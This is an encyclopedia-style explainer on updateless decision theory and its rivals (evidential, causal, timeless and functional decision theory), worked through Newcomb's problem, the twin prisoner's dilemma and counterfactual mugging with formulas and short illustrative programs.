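# Updateless decision theory and correlations without causal links

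## Decision rules, predictors and the updateless idea

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it does not know for certain what each option would bring. Ordinarily, an agent that learns something revises its beliefs and then picks the option that looks best by the revised beliefs. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a fairly young proposal, the agent instead responds to what it learns in the way that looks best by its earlier, unrevised beliefs.

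Updateless decision theory grew out of problems in which a choice correlates with something it does not cause. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor forecasts whether an agent will take only a closed box or also the thousand dollars beside it. Based on that forecast, the predictor has already either put a million dollars in the box or left it empty. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and defends causal decision theory, the academic standard. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also finds no consensus and attributes this partly to authors who leave their key terms vague.

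### Expected utility and the word "if"

The rival theories share a good deal. All of them tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of means to given ends. A utility function u puts a number on each possible outcome w, higher for better. A probability function puts a number between 0 and 1 on how likely the outcome is. To rate an act a, the agent multiplies the two for each outcome and adds up:

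EU(a) = Σ P(w, if a) × u(w)

The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* show why the "if a" is needed. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that she is better off with a free evening whether she passes or fails, so she concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of whether she studies. Suppose that a pass is worth 10 and the free evening 1, and that she passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.4 if she does not. Studying then has an expected value of 9, and not studying has an expected value of 5.

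Nobody disputes this case, but theories disagree about what "if she studies" means when studying is a sign of something as well as a cause of something. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write the general formula with a special arrow in place of the "if" and treat the competing theories as different readings of that arrow, so the theories can differ even if they agree about what is worth having.

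### Evidence, causes and a wet street

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability. The agent imagines getting the news that it has done a, and asks how well things would then probably stand. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about; in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the dependence is "causal rather than merely evidential". As formulas:

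EDT: choose the act a that maximises E(u | A = a)

CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(u | do(A = a))

E is the expectation, or probability-weighted average, and the vertical bar means "given". An agent that has already observed something adds the observation after the bar in either formula.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It operates on a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Every node has a rule that computes its value from the nodes whose arrows lead into it. The operation do(A = a) deletes the rule for A, cuts the arrows that lead into A, sets A to a, and recomputes the variables downstream, leaving everything else unchanged. Sjölander does the same with equations by deleting the equation for the act and writing the constant a wherever the act appears in the others.

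This surgery keeps some correlations and discards others. Rain correlates with a wet street because rain wets streets. That correlation survives a "do", since the street would still get wet if somebody could switch the rain on.

In the same example, a neighbour carries an umbrella on nine rainy days out of ten and on one dry day out of ten. Seeing the umbrella raises the probability of rain from 30% to about 79%. Making the neighbour carry an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the operation do(umbrella) cuts the arrow from rain to umbrella and leaves the probability of rain at 30%. The umbrella and the wet street are also correlated, although neither affects the other, because rain causes both.

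Two events with no causal link between them can also become correlated once someone observes a common effect of both. Suppose a cleaning truck washes the street on two days in ten, independently of the weather, and the street is wet exactly when it has rained or the truck has passed. A person who sees a wet street and then learns that no truck came can be certain that it rained. If they learn instead that the truck did come, the probability of rain falls back to its original 30%. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, build a blackmail puzzle on this pattern, in which a message arrives only when a forecast of the agent's reply and a hidden piece of news match in a certain way.

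EDT counts all these correlations. An EDT agent that dislikes rain, and knows nothing about its own motives beyond such frequencies, has some reason to leave its umbrella at home, because doing so would be good news about the weather. The philosopher David Lewis called this an irrational policy of managing the news. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent that knows why it is reaching for the umbrella has already learned anything it could learn from doing so. CDT doesn't need this defence because it counts only the correlations that the act produces. Where the act produces all of them, as with the student, EDT and CDT agree.

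Predictors complicate this picture. A predictor (often called Omega) is anyone or anything whose output depends on a forecast of the agent's choice. In a causal graph, the agent's earlier character shapes both the forecast and today's act, so a "do" on the act leaves the forecast unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares think this leaves out a connection. Two working calculators will both answer 7336 when given 6288 + 1048, even if humans built one and aliens the other, with no shared history. Their outputs vary together because both come from the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, though "logical dependence" is a plainer name. It excludes mere coincidence. If both calculators happened to be pink, making one green instead would not have changed the other's color. On this view, a predictor with a good enough model of an agent runs the same computation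 as the agent.

### Choosing from the prior

An observation is anything the agent learns before it acts. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it held before the observation. Updating on an observation means discarding the possibilities that conflict with it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, so with two possible observations and two actions there are four policies. CDT and EDT in their ordinary forms are updateful, meaning that they evaluate actions using beliefs already updated on the observation.

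UDT comes in two versions.

UDT 1.0: on observing o, choose the action a that maximises E(u | my response to o is a)

UDT 1.1: find the policy π that maximises E(u | my policy is π), then do what π assigns to o

Both expectations use the prior, and o appears in them only in the description of the option ("what I do on seeing o"). The agent uses o to select its response, but not as evidence about which world it is in.

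That sounds like a recipe for folly, and mostly it makes no difference. Write r for "my response to o is a". The quantity that UDT 1.0 maximises splits in two:

E(u | r) = P(o | r) × E(u | o and r) + P(not o | r) × E(u | not o and r)

In everyday life, a person's response to o has no bearing on whether o happens or on the payoff if it does not. The two probabilities and the last expectation are then the same for every a, so the best response is the one that maximises E(u | o and r), which is also what an updating agent would choose. UDT differs from updating only when the response changes how likely o is or what the payoff is when o does not occur, and a predictor can bring about either.

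Wei Dai, a computer engineer, included a check of this kind in the post that proposed UDT, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores the answers. Although the agent has no instruction to update, its answer after one red ball affects its score only in the orders of drawing that begin with red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. The best answer is therefore 4/9, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives.

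### From TDT to FDT

The theory took shape on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, started in February 2009. Yudkowsky had been discussing a "timeless decision theory" (TDT) there but had not published it. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai had sent a forerunner of UDT to a mailing list in 2006. Dai saw little hope that TDT would be published soon and on 13 August 2009 posted a synthesis of the forum's ideas, which was later named "updateless".

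Dai asks the reader to take the place of a program S, which receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output Y. The world is another program, or a list of candidate programs, that calls S. The reader must consider what would follow if S returned Y on input X. This includes the effects everywhere the world calls S on X, and everywhere it calls a different subroutine that logically must return the same output. No real program could trace all these consequences, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for the logical facts the program has not worked out. He leaves open how to build one. This is the problem of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

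Tyrrell McAllister's short note *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* turned Dai's prose into formal definitions. The intuition becomes a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the world's programs would produce the history E if the agent answered input X with output Y. UDT 1.0 returns the Y that maximizes Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E). In UDT 1.1, the function takes a mapping f from inputs to outputs in place of X and Y, so the agent can find the best mapping before any input arrives and then look up its answer. Dai had made this change on 18 February 2010, after noticing that copies of an agent can fail to coordinate if each chooses one response at a time.

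*Timeless Decision Theory* (TDT; Yudkowsky, 2010) keeps Pearl's causal diagrams but adds nodes for the outputs of abstract computations. A TDT agent asks what the world would be like if the computation it is now running had this or that output, and it expects every other instance of the computation to have the same output. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares posted its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), in October 2017. FDT's formula closely resembles CDT's but intervenes on a different node: choose the a that maximises E(u | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where P holds the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is the observation. CDT conditions on x, whereas in FDT a new observation changes which node the agent intervenes on, so x is again part of the option's description. Yudkowsky and Soares write the formula with single actions but say they prefer to apply it to policies.

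Philosophers had reached parts of updateless decision theory earlier or independently. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier with advocating in 1994 that agents choose whole policies, Christopher Meacham with describing in 2010 a procedure much like Dai's, and Wolfgang Spohn with independently developing the idea that an agent should treat itself as determining the output of its decision procedure.

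### Two separate questions

UDT combines what Soares and Fallenstein call policy selection and logical counterfactuals, two ideas that can be adopted separately. Policy selection answers the question of whether to evaluate choices with prior or updated beliefs. A logical counterfactual states what would be true if a fixed computation gave a different output from the one it gives. Logical counterfactuals answer the question of what to let vary with the choice: its effects, everything it is evidence for, or everything that logically depends on it. Every decision rule has to answer both questions, even if only by default.

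Two stories from the same paper show that the questions are separate. In one, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has its source code and can use it to predict the agent perfectly. The researcher also has a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if sure that the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, an ordinary CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An updateless version of CDT judges policies from the prior, where a policy of paying costs $100 million and a policy of refusing costs nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus. So it refuses. It still counts only causal effects, which are enough here because the policy is in the code before the researcher reads it.

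In a second version, the researcher works from an old copy of the agent's original code, and the agent has a chance to rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides. Nothing the agent does to itself can causally affect the old copy. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even updateless CDT pays in this version, because it treats the copy's behaviour as independent of its own choice. An agent that treats the copy's reasoning as logically tied to its own will rewrite itself to refuse, expecting the copy to make the same decision, and the researcher will foresee a refusal. Changing the agent's beliefs was enough in the first version, but here the agent must also change which facts it treats as varying with its choice.

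*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses this separation as operations on a diagram. In a mechanised causal graph, each variable has a second node, its mechanism, which sets the probability of each of the variable's values given the variable's direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as its policy when there is only one decision to make. An arrow from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction represents a predictor. The prediction then depends on the agent's decision rule, and the act is what that rule produces when the agent decides.

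On such a graph, the theories differ in which node they operate on and how. CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from rule to act, so the act carries no information about the rule or the forecast. EDT conditions on the act, which keeps the arrow and makes the act evidence about both. An updateless theory evaluates the rule instead of the act and does not condition on the observation. Both changes are necessary. An agent that chose among rules while still conditioning on its observation would weigh only the worlds in which it made that observation, and MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which it would act differently from an ordinary updateful agent.

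The functional row of the resulting scheme uses logical interventions instead of physical ones. A physical intervention on a program's policy changes only what one machine runs, while a logical intervention changes what the source code outputs wherever it runs. It therefore also changes the output of the twin and the stolen copy.

| What varies with the choice | Updateful | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
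| Evidence | EDT: condition on the act and the observation | Updateless EDT: condition on the policy |
| Physical effects | CDT: intervene on the act, condition on the observation | Updateless CDT: intervene on the policy |
| Logical dependents | Updateful FDT: intervene on the act in a logical graph, condition on the observation | FDT: intervene on the policy in a logical graph |

Making a decision theory updateless changes its choice in some problems but not in others. In Newcomb's problem, CDT takes the thousand dollars, while updateless CDT leaves them behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Against an identical twin, updateless CDT defects just as CDT does. The players observe nothing before choosing, so it cannot matter whether they use prior or updated beliefs. EDT cooperates with the twin even without being updateless.

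In the three problems on which MacDermott and colleagues compare the six cells, updateless EDT matches FDT and updateful FDT matches EDT, so there are fewer than six patterns of behaviour. In other problems, updateless EDT seems to differ from FDT only where philosophers suspect the problem is badly defined, as in some versions of the umbrella case in which a common cause lies behind the act. Updateful FDT and EDT disagree even in uncontroversial problems, such as the blackmail puzzle in which a message arrives only when forecast and hidden news match up. Dai's own theory, UDT, is also hard to classify. Dai meant it to be evidential, and its formulas use the upright bar that marks conditioning, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with FDT because the dependence Dai has in mind seems to be logical. They add that neither theory has a formal definition that would settle the matter.

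The theories also differ in how much they require of the agent. To apply EDT, an agent in principle needs only to observe similar agents in the same situation and record how they fare. CDT requires an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way no predictor could have foreseen, and updateless CDT requires one that assigns whole decision rules. Nobody can yet describe the corresponding experiment for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares take the logical graph as given and concede that finding its structure is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the theory's verdicts lack a basis without a way to compute what would happen if a fixed function had a different output. His objection seems right for the general theory, but it has less force in a case like the stolen code, where the story specifies which things vary together.

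Because UDT evaluates from the prior, it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant observe in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An idealised Bayesian reasoner meets that condition because its prior contains all the possibilities from the start, but people and real machines do not.

A deeper disagreement is over whether an agent should follow the prior even when it can. Suppose that the researcher with the virus sometimes misjudges a refuser and releases it anyway, with probability q. Refusing then costs $150 million × q on average, while paying costs a sure $100 million, so refusing remains the better policy as long as q is below two thirds. But a refuser who does face the virus knowingly loses $50 million more than it had to. MacDermott and colleagues answer that CDT and EDT agents would choose to commit themselves in advance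 in such cases, and that an agent which simply acts as it would have committed to act gets the same results without needing the commitment. Some causal decision theorists, among them Simon Burgess and James Joyce, agree that an agent can rationally want to commit to refusing beforehand, but hold that it can still be rational to pay if no commitment is in place.

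## Newcomb's problem and the identical twin

In Newcomb's problem, an agent takes either an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000 (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent knows this rule and the predictor's record but sees nothing that reveals the prediction before choosing, so the dispute is over what the agent should treat as varying with its choice.

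### How accurate the predictor must be

Let q be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. A one-boxer gets the million whenever the predictor is right. A two-boxer gets $1,000 for sure and the million only when the predictor is wrong. Given each choice, the expected payoffs are:

One box: 1,000,000 × q

Both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − q)

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × q > 1,001,000, or q > 0.5005. At q = 0.9, one-boxing yields $900,000 on average and two-boxing $101,000. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough because the possible prize is a thousand times the sure one. For a sure prize x and a possible prize z, the break-even point is (1 + x/z)/2, so cutting the million to $10,000 raises it to 0.55. Nozick presumed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal disagrees, and points out that anyone who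 accepts this calculation at 95% should also accept it at 51%.

This is EDT's calculation, and it requires q to be the agent's own probability, given everything the agent knows about itself. Neal takes an example from a published story about an oracle, Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy student. If the contestant knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can work out that the box is empty before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what it contains, and even under EDT she should take both.

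CDT instead uses the agent's probability p that the million is in the box, which is the same for both acts because the act has no effect on the contents. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × p + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p and q are.

### One procedure, called twice

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, writes Newcomb's problem as a short program. In Python it looks like this, with 1 for one box and 2 for both:

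```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The program runs the agent's decision procedure twice. The first call is the prediction, and the second is the act.

A UDT agent looks through the world program for every place that runs its own procedure and finds two. It first supposes that the procedure returns 1, so the first call fills the opaque box, the second leaves the thousand behind, and the program returns 1,000,000. It then supposes that the procedure returns 2, so the first call leaves the box empty, the second takes the thousand, and the program returns 1,000. The agent prefers the larger number and returns 1. The box is full because the same procedure gives the same answer in both places.

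A CDT agent treats the first call as fixed and chooses only what the second should return. It therefore considers payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, which no run of this program can produce because they would require the two calls to return different numbers. Adding a line that reverses the first answer with probability 1 − q models a fallible predictor. The UDT agent's expected payoffs are then the two given above, and its break-even point is again q = 0.5005.

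Slepnev also describes how an agent could do this supposing mechanically. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". When the search ends, it returns the A that came with the largest U. Both implications it needs here follow from the world program alone, without using the agent's own code. One of them has a false premise, since a deterministic agent returns only one number. But the agent cannot tell which one during the search, and it makes the premise of the implication with the larger U true by returning that A.

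As in Dai's proposal, the first line could instead call a separately written function that provably gives the same answers. The world program might then contain no visible reference to the agent. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes what UDT agents control as constant programs, which take no inputs and whose output is already settled. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because any deterministic agent also controls a future that is already settled.

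### Two rooms, light-years apart

A prisoner's dilemma between copies removes the predictor. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Suppose that the twins are identical deterministic programs with identical inputs. One twin's payoff is then:

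```
def payoff():
    from_twin = 0 if agent() == "defect" else 1000000
    extra = 1000 if agent() == "defect" else 0
    return from_twin + extra
```

Here the first call is the other twin's choice and the second is the agent's own. Apart from the labels, this program is the same as the Newcomb program, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. If the procedure returns "cooperate", both calls return it and the payoff is 1,000,000. If it returns "defect", the payoff is 1,000. So a UDT agent cooperates, and so does its twin.

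The correlation is easier to see if each twin has a whiteboard and their rooms are several light-years apart. Both twins write the same words, though no signal has had time to travel between them. Even if they were offered ten million dollars to make the boards differ, they would fail, because any trick that occurs to one occurs to the other. A twin that reasons "whatever the other does, I gain by defecting" is comparing outcomes that the set-up rules out.

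In the twin case, one procedure runs in two places and fixes what happens in both, which is a more careful description than saying that each twin controls the other's hand. The twins need only the same way of deciding the dilemma to make the same move in it, whereas they would need the same whole mind to draw the same picture. Two people who would draw different pictures may still work through the payoffs by the same rule, and a predictor may foresee that someone will take one box without knowing what they would draw. If the other player is an imperfect copy that matches the agent's choice with probability q, the calculation is the same as for a fallible predictor, and cooperating has the higher expected payoff when q is above 0.5005.

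The twin is a harder case for CDT than a predictor that works by simulation. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a human being would require a detailed simulation of their thoughts, and that this simulation would be conscious and unable to tell whether it was the original. Someone facing the boxes then can't rule out being the simulation, in which case their choice causally determines whether the real box is filled. At even odds, one-boxing gains the real person $500,000 on average and costs them $500, so CDT recommends it. Neal concludes that CDT is right in every version of Newcomb's problem. But both twins are real, and each wants money only for itself. Defecting causes the agent to have $1,000 more whichever twin it is, so uncertainty about who it is gives CDT no reason to cooperate.

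### What two calculators have in common

The two calculators from the FDT paper illustrate this kind of connection. They agree because they work out the same sum, so someone who reads one display can be nearly certain what the other shows, barring a fault such as a cosmic ray striking a circuit. But painting, moving or smashing one calculator would not affect the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares count ordinary causal dependence as a special case of the same relation. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and logically, since a different output would have led to a different note. Logical dependence also holds for the second calculator, which no one in Paris can affect. When an FDT agent imagines deciding differently, it imagines every correct calculation of that decision changing too, including the one in the predictor's head.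 If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent compares only taking the opaque box when it is 99% likely to be full with taking both boxes when the opaque one is 99% likely to be empty.

The difficulty is that logic fixes what a function returns on a given input. If it returns 1, supposing that it returns 2 is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They regard the problem as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. They also consider avoiding it by having the agent ask what would happen if it ran a different function. This does not help, because the predictor modelled the function that the agent actually runs, so the agent must still imagine the predictor getting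 a logically impossible answer.

As with the stolen code, the difficulty hardly matters in the programs above, where both calls are visible. It matters more when a human psychologist has a hunch about the agent, because we then have to decide how much of the psychologist's thinking counts as the agent's own computation.

### The case for both boxes

Two-boxing is a respectable position. In a 2009 survey reported in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, 31% of 931 philosophers favoured or leaned towards taking two boxes, and 21% favoured or leaned towards taking one. Among the 31 specialists in decision theory, the figures were 61% and 26%.

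The argument from dominance needs only four numbers:

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in each column. The agent doesn't need to know which column it is in or how likely each is, so the predictor's record, which bears only on those probabilities, is irrelevant.

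Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* quotes a version by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel that makes the argument more vivid. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The Friday before, he deposited a million dollars in your account if he thought you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he thought you would accept. He has been right about all but one of two hundred people. The bank has already recorded your balance, so turning down the thousand dollars will not raise it.

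Schwarz discusses a related argument in which a friend has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she sees there, she would advise you to take both boxes. It is sensible to follow the advice of a well-wisher who knows more than you do, and you do not need to ask her because you already know what she would say. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has answered a similar argument by saying that the agent faces a different problem after getting the information, because its act is then no longer evidence about the box. This answer is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that evidence of this sort was never a reason to act.

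A defender of logical dependence can object that reading down a column of the table assumes the agent could switch rows without changing the column. If the predictor filled the box by running the agent's procedure, a different output would have come with a different column, and with a perfect predictor two of the four cells cannot occur. The friend's advice has the same flaw, because she takes the box's contents as given.

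Neal's strongest point against this is that a feasible predictor would not work that way. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose descendants differ in religion, reading, diet and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. A predictor with access to library loans, church lists or bowling scores is right 80% of the time. The agent does not know which of these cues matters or why. Neal argues that if it knew the whole causal story, it would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since that holds for every story that might be true, it should take both boxes even without knowing which story is true.

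Against such a predictor, FDT would seem to recommend two boxes, as he does. A bowling score does not depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure, so FDT treats the forecast as fixed whatever the agent chooses. EDT still recommends one box if the agent's choice remains evidence of the forecast at 80% accuracy. UDT's advice depends on whether the bar in its formula means ordinary conditioning or logical dependence, and the same ambiguity matters when a lesion replaces the predictor. The break-even accuracy of 0.5005 is therefore enough for FDT only when the accuracy comes from something that tracks the agent's reasoning.

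### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers famously ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and both groups can foresee this.

Two-boxers reply that they and one-boxers never received the same offer. As Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a one-boxer who leaves with a million chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum, while a two-boxer who leaves with a thousand chose between $1,000 and nothing and took the larger. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a first-class ticket does not make them rich. Schwarz also imagines a dinner at which the host offers a five-star menu to guests with a record of endorsing CDT, and rotten rat meat or stale bread to those who endorse EDT. The causal theorists eat better, but this does not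 prove anything about rational choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be rigged. For example, a predictor could reward only agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that they should choose alphabetically. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is rigged. The dinner host pays people for their theory, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, whatever the reason, so an agent who follows any theory can get the million by predictably leaving the thousand behind.

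The dispute is about what counts as facing the same choice. Schwarz compares only people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box, and among them two-boxers always get $1,000 more. Ahmed groups people by what they know when they choose, and in those groups one-boxers do better. FDT's defenders use a still broader group that includes both people who see a full box and people who see an empty one, which matters when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his grouping and says that the others have none for theirs.

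A bet that Schwarz takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius shows that the retort can also count against EDT. The Yankees beat the Red Sox nine times in ten. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win. An EDT agent backs the Red Sox in both cases, because it would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. It loses 70 cents a game on average, while a CDT agent backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise finds that the money evidentialists make in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise. An updateless agent avoids the loss because it still chooses by its prior after hearing the prediction, and under that prior always backing the Yankees gains 70 cents a game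 on average while always backing the Red Sox loses 70 cents.

Neal has a case in which the retort fails entirely. In his impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes one forecast for the whole population, based on what most people in a sample chose. Participants learn only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. An agent that finds the two equally likely and considers itself typical can take its own choice as a clue:

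P(most people one-box | I one-box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore recommends one box, as in the original problem. But the opaque boxes are either all full or all empty, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers playing alongside them. One-boxers can fairly ask two-boxers why they aren't rich only in cases where a different choice would have been accompanied by a different offer.

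### Making the theory itself a variable

In a June 2026 paper, Sjölander proposes a way to score decision theories. Suppose a policy-maker could set the decision theory of a whole population, for instance through education. A theory's score is the average payoff if everyone followed it.

His model of Newcomb's problem treats the agent's decision theory as a variable with an arrow to the act and another to the prediction. The second arrow allows for a predictor that reads signs of how the agent thinks, such as eye movements or neural activity. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction. Write x for the small sum and z for the large one. The score of a theory is then:

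x × P(two-boxing under d) + z × (1 − P(forecast of two-boxing under d))

CDT agents always two-box. EDT agents one-box if the forecasts correlate strongly enough with the acts, which for these prizes means q > 0.5005. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. CDT scores higher if Δ < x/z, and EDT scores higher if Δ > x/z. With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001.

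Δ is a causal effect, and it can be far smaller than the correlation between forecasts and acts. A predictor that relies on age and sex might be right 80% of the time in the current population. If the government then converted everyone to EDT, their ages and sexes would not change, so the forecasts would not change either. Δ would be 0, and each convert would be $1,000 poorer than under CDT. If instead an agent's decision theory fully determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and the agent is $999,000 richer under EDT than under CDT.

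The result also assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and that any two theories prescribing the same act lead to the same chance of a two-boxing forecast. Under the second assumption, every theory that always one-boxes gets the same score as EDT, so FDT and UDT would match EDT where they one-box. Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, requires agents to maximise their own payoff under each act instead of the population's average. He proves that no theory scores higher than this one if agents' beliefs are correct and theories affect payoffs only through the acts they prescribe. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet the condition on payoffs, because the theory also affects the forecast. Personal decision theory two-boxes there and ties with CDT.

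A theory that recommends randomising can sometimes do better than all of these. If a predictor forecasts two-boxing only for agents that are more than 50% likely to two-box, an agent that decides by tossing a fair coin always gets the million and averages $1,000,500. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises.

Sjölander's measure fixes the decision theory before the predictor makes its forecast. According to Schwarz, everyone accepts that a person who could, before the prediction, shape how they will choose should become a one-boxer. A two-boxer can therefore accept the whole analysis as advice about what to teach, and still deny that it applies to someone already facing the boxes.

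## Counterfactual mugging and transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses. In other problems, the agent sees how things have turned out before it chooses, and a predictor has already acted on a forecast of how the agent would respond to that information. The agent's prior and updated beliefs can then support different acts.

### A request for ten dollars

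Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and hands over $100 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows all this and sees that the coin has landed heads. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, posed the problem with $100 and $10,000. The smaller sums come from Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*. As a program, the problem looks like this:

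```
def world(coin):
    would_pay = agent("heads") == "pay"
    if coin == "heads":
        return -10 if would_pay else 0
    return 100 if would_pay else 0
```

On tails, Omega runs the agent's procedure on the input "heads", which the agent never receives in that world. The agent's response to heads therefore affects its payoff when the coin lands tails, which is one of the two ways updateless and updateful advice can differ. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the agent has updated on heads, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is still worth $0. UDT pays, while CDT, EDT and TDT refuse. The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* gives failures of this kind as the reason that UDT and FDT superseded TDT.

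Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin toss, so it couldn't have signed a contract beforehand that made refusing more expensive than paying. Omega will never return, so the agent has no reputation to protect. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost all branches of a quantum multiverse, so the agent can't justify paying by assuming it has many richer copies in other branches.

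One reader defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed tails instead. Omega arrives and says that it would have handed over the prize, but it simulated asking the agent for the money and the agent refused. Anyone who heard this would wish they were the sort of person who pays, and before the toss heads and tails are equally likely. This is a good argument for wanting to be such a person, but the main dispute is whether it is also a reason to pay after heads.

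Updating is only part of the reason CDT refuses to pay. According to LessWrong's *updateless decision theory*, a CDT agent will commit to paying if it can do so before Omega scans it, because the commitment then affects the simulation. After the scan, it declines to commit even if it has not yet seen the coin. An EDT agent will commit at any time before it sees the coin, if it believes its choice is correlated with the simulation's. Under either theory, an agent that thinks it might be the simulation can also pay without having committed. If it gives even odds to being the simulation and cares only about the real agent's money, paying loses $10 half the time and gains $100 the other half, which again gives an expected gain of $45.

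UDT's recommendation depends on which predictors are likely under the agent's prior. Another of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, who gives a prize to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, and that No-mega's prize is also $100. Then a policy of paying Omega is worth $45 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $100 × p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. An agent that considered the two equally likely would refuse. This problem doesn't arise in Nesov's story because the agent has no reason to expect a No-mega.

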